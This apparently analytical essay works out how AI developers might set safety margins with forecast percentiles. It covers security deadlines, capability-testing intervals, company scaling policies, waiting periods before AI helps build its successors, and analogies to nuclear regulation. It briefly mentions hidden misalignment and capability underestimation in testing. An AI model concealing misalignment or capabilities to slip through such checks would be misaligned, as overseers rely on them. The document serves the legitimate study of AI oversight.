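Suppose a developer wants security good enough to keep out a foreign government's hackers by the time its AI reaches some dangerous level. Finishing early wastes money, and finishing late leaves the model exposed. Let T be the date AI reaches that level, d the date the security is ready, and k the cost of a month's lateness divided by the cost of a month's earliness. Postponing d by a month costs k if T has already passed and saves 1 if it hasn't. These effects cancel out on average when:

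k × P(T ≤ d) = 1 − P(T ≤ d), so P(T ≤ d) = 1/(1 + k)

The best date is therefore the 5th percentile of the arrival date if k is 19 and the 1st percentile if k is 99. The quantile score rewards honest percentiles for the same reason, except that errors lose points instead of causing real losses.

The table assumes that the developer's forecast for T is a bell curve with a median five years away and a standard deviation of two years.

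| Cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Best percentile | Time left to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 5 years |
| 9 | 10th | 2.4 years |
| 19 | 5th | 1.7 years |
| 99 | 1st | 4 months |

Nobody knows k precisely, but aiming too early does less harm here than aiming too late. A developer that uses the 5th percentile when it should use the 1st raises its expected loss by 40%, while the opposite error raises it by 16%.

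A company's k can also differ from society's. Suppose society's k is 99, but the company bears the full cost of being early and only a tenth of the cost of being late. Its k is then 9.9, so it would prepare for about the 9th percentile and finish two years later than society would want. The company and its critics could therefore disagree about the deadline even if they agreed on the forecast.

The rule assumes that harm grows steadily with each month of delay. Some harms don't, such as model theft, because a thief needs to copy the model only once. If being late at all causes a fixed loss L, and each month of earliness causes a loss c, the developer should finish when the chance of arrival in the coming month reaches c/L. If L is a thousand times c, that happens at about the 0.9th percentile of the same bell curve. A different curve with the same 1st percentile could give a different date,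 because the date depends on how steeply the curve rises there.

### A testing schedule

Suppose the latest test finds that AI's time horizon is two doublings below a dangerous level. AI will reach that level in eight months if the horizon doubles every four months, or in four months if it doubles every two. The longest safe interval between tests is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time, so a developer has to choose which doubling time to plan for.

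Suppose the developer forecasts how long AI will take to reach the dangerous level, with a median of four months and a 5th percentile of two months. A lognormal distribution fitted to those two points gives the chance that AI reaches that level before the next test.

| Interval between tests | Doubling time that would defeat it | Chance of a doubling time that short |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Under 4 months | 50% |
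| 6 months | Under 3 months | 25% |
| 4 months | Under 2 months | 5% |
| 3 months | Under 1.5 months | 1% |

Lowering the accepted risk from 5% to 1% shortens the interval between tests by only a month. Since the extra tests are probably a small burden compared with the harm, the developer may not need to decide which percentile is right.

The schedule is tighter if the developer needs time to respond. If running the tests and installing safeguards takes two months, the four-month interval becomes two months and the three-month interval becomes one. Measurement error can eliminate the remaining time. For example, the top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 2.5 doublings above the estimate. A developer with a two-doubling margin should therefore measure the distance to danger from the top of that confidence interval.

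No fixed interval between tests protects against a jump of two doublings in one release, because the developer could finish the new model the day after a test. The developer could instead widen its safety margin by installing safeguards at a lower capability level. In the earlier model of yearly progress with a 3% chance of a jump, a developer that tests once a year would have to install safeguards 6.9 doublings before the dangerous level to cover 99% of years. At METR's long-run pace, the safeguards would have to be ready nearly four years before they are likely to be needed.

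Testing during training costs less. The developer pauses at fixed compute intervals to test the unfinished model, which can reveal a large gain before the run ends. This method works only if the ability builds up over the run, and it misses gains from later fine-tuning or better tools.

### The first company rules

Early company policies used steps of this kind. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It also called for a buffer, so that a test would give warning while a dangerous ability was still a sixfold increase away. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold step but lengthened the interval to six months. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for "early warning" tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2023 framework used a twofold step.

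An example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) helps convert these steps into time. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, twice the normal rate of progress means 81-fold growth a year, because two years' progress happens in one.

| Increase in effective compute | Time at 9-fold a year | Time at 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
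| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

Testing after each set increase in effective compute makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up, whereas a calendar interval has to be right in advance. At the faster rate, effective compute grows ninefold in six months. That is more than Anthropic's sixfold buffer, so the company would have depended on its fourfold trigger. Even then, testing at fourfold steps leaves only a factor of 1.5 within the buffer for responding, or about a month at the faster rate.

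Anthropic did not fully follow its own rule. *Provision record*, from the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, quotes the company's admission that it completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, a minor delay. A much more serious problem was that the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so nobody knew how large the margin was. Some tests also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and omitting these can make a model look weaker than it is.

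The companies behind these rules didn't say how likely a dangerous ability was to appear within one step, though the multiples may well have been sensible. Later frameworks moved away from fixed multiples. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets the company test more often, or lower the score that triggers an alert, if faster progress makes its buffer inadequate. OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in April 2025.

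### Anthropic's current policy

Under the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The company can test more often than it reports. But six months is 1.5 doublings if the doubling time is four months, and three if it is two months. The 30-day deadline is much safer, but it starts only when Anthropic decides that the risk has grown.

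Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Its policy therefore asks for strong arguments that a model is safe and sets no fixed buffer. The policy lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. If a company accepted a 5% chance of crossing each one unnoticed, its chance of missing at least one would be between 5% and 20%, depending on how often the misses happened together.

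The threshold for automated research includes a margin in time, because it is met when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubled rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of November 10, 2026, which states that Anthropic had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this assessment uncertain.

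The policy has the company act on a forecast, as the cost-ratio rule recommends, but doesn't specify how sure the company has to be. With k at 19, the company should act once the chance that it has crossed the threshold reaches 5%. If "expect" in the policy means more likely than not, it would act much later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. If that is the same threshold, Anthropic's announcement came almost four months after the company may have crossed it, which is the entire margin in the testing example with a two-month doubling time.

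Judgment plays a large part because many of the tests are now too easy for the models. In February 2026, Anthropic's case that its models couldn't automate research relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk. A survey that small can easily miss a minority view. If one employee in twenty had noticed signs of danger that the others missed, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 44% of the time.

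### Waiting periods

A developer can also keep a margin of time between finishing a model and using it to build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes that legislation include a speed limit on AI that improves its own successors. He suggests that companies at first wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

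Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Amodei gives no probability for any of these periods.

A waiting period mainly affects the fast tail. A 60-day wait allows at most about six rounds a year in which a new model helps build its successor. A 90-day wait allows four, and a 14-day wait allows 26. A limit of six might not constrain a company at today's pace, but it would if each model could build the next in a few weeks. The wait doesn't limit how much each round adds, so a large jump could still happen within a single round.

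The wait also has to be long enough for someone to find a problem. METR's study of faster research at Anthropic used internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A 90-day wait would cover a study of that length, but a 14-day wait would end nine weeks too early. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report, which is more than twice as long as its waiting period. Two weeks is enough for quick automated tests but probably not for a careful investigation of an unexpected result.

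Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

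Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The figures Lifland reports are also medians from wide distributions. A planner would want to know how much time waiting gains in the fastest 5% of cases, which leave the least time for safety work, and a median delay doesn't show that.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait wholly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, so the waits would total 84 days. His objection is strong if the waits are meant to gain years for alignment research, which he and Lifland both want, but weaker if they are meant to catch obvious faults before a model influences its successor.

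### Elicited tails in nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used elicited percentiles to help set a safety margin. American reactors need emergency cooling that can handle a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. Since engineers consider such a break extremely unlikely, the NRC wanted to know whether it could base its main requirements on a smaller break. Operating records contained too few breaks to answer this, and physical models of cracking were too uncertain.

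NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) describes how a panel of 12 specialists supplied the estimates. A few of them first worked out frequencies for well-defined base cases. In day-long individual interviews, panelists then compared other conditions with a base case and said how many times more or less likely a break would be. For each ratio they gave a middle value and two bounds, with a 5% chance that the true ratio lay beyond each bound. They could revise their answers after the interview and again after a group meeting.

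Analysts fitted lognormal curves to the panelists' answers. They widened the ranges only for panelists who had been unusually confident, because widening every range could produce "large, unsupportable increases" in the estimates. The table gives the results for boiling-water reactors, one of the two main American types.

| Breaks wider than | Median, per million reactor-years | Mean | 95th percentile |
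|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 inches | 9.7 | 29 | 110 |
| 7 inches | 2.2 | 7.3 | 29 |
| 18 inches | 0.29 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 41 inches | 0.0003 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

Suppose a regulator wanted the strictest requirements to cover every pipe break expected more than ten times per million reactor-years. Interpolation on a log scale would put the cutoff at about 3 inches using the median estimates, 6 using the means and 13 using the 95th percentiles. The choice of percentile therefore changes the pipe width the cooling system must handle by a factor of about four.

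The method for pooling the experts' answers affected the results more than any other analysis choice the NRC tested. The NRC averaged the estimates on a log scale, which gave results close to the panel's median. A linear pool gave much higher means and 95th percentiles. The NRC therefore declined to recommend one set of numbers for every purpose. When its staff chose break sizes for a proposed rule, they considered the full range of results across methods.

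The NRC could check the experts' estimates against operating records only for the smallest breaks, because no larger break had ever happened. For boiling-water reactors, the experts' mean estimate of how often these breaks occur was less than 20% above the recorded rate. For pressurized-water reactors, the other main type, it was about twice the recorded rate, partly because panelists expected more failures from one kind of corrosion. The estimates for larger breaks, which mattered most for the rule, remained unchecked.

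AI forecasters could borrow the use of ratios. An expert may find it easier to judge whether next year's gain could be three times last year's than to state a 99th percentile from scratch. But the forecasters would have to work much faster than the NRC did. Its *Notice of Availability of Draft Report for Comment* (2005) invited comments in October 2005, two and a half years before the final version appeared. At its long-run pace, AI's time horizon would double between four and five times in that period, so the old base cases would be of little use.

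### Elicited AI risk models

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks in 2025. Each one divides an attack into steps. Human experts, and AI models standing in for them, estimated how an AI system with given benchmark scores would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do. A simulation then repeatedly drew random values from these estimates to produce a range for the total harm.

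These models estimate damage, which forecasts of capability leave out. Suppose experts think that AI above a certain benchmark score would add $10 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks. If the chance of reaching that score next year is 1%, the expected damage is $100 million, and if it is 5%, the expected damage is $500 million. The damage estimate also has its own tail, and it would be sensible to ask experts about the total as well as the steps, as with the Rhine dikes.

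### Does a number give false assurance?

A developer that announces a 1% risk may reassure people more than the evidence justifies. In the testing example, a three-month interval has a 1% chance of failing if the developer's forecast is right. But people's ranges are usually too narrow. If the range for the doubling time should have been 1.5 times as wide on the log scale, the true chance is about 6%. The developer probably wouldn't discover the error from a few years of tests, and its board might use the 1% figure to justify cutting other safeguards.

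However, a safety margin set without a numerical estimate still depends on a guess. A developer with the same forecast that tests every six months accepts a 25% chance of reaching the dangerous level between tests, whether or not anyone has calculated it. People may accept that schedule even if they would object to a 25% risk.

Verbal estimates can hide differences just as large. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes one severe kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If these phrases mean 5% and 60%, the chance of unmitigated misalignment is 2%. If they mean 1% and 80%, it is 0.2%. The same report lists sudden changes in capability with scale as a limitation of its analysis, but readers can't tell from the headings how much that possibility adds to the risk. In an earlier report, Anthropic judged the overall risk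 from Claude Mythos Preview to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which doesn't show how much higher.

False assurance is most dangerous when someone uses a small probability to remove a safeguard. The proposed nuclear rule was such a case, and the NRC's staff had good reason not to rely on a single set of estimates. Using a tail estimate to add tests is less risky, since a mistake would mainly lead to unnecessary testing.

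A developer can also publish the forecast behind its testing schedule so that others can check it. For example, it could explain that it tests every four months because it sees only a 5% chance of a doubling time below two months. If the measured doubling time then fell below two months, outsiders would know that the schedule was too slow and could press the developer to test more often.
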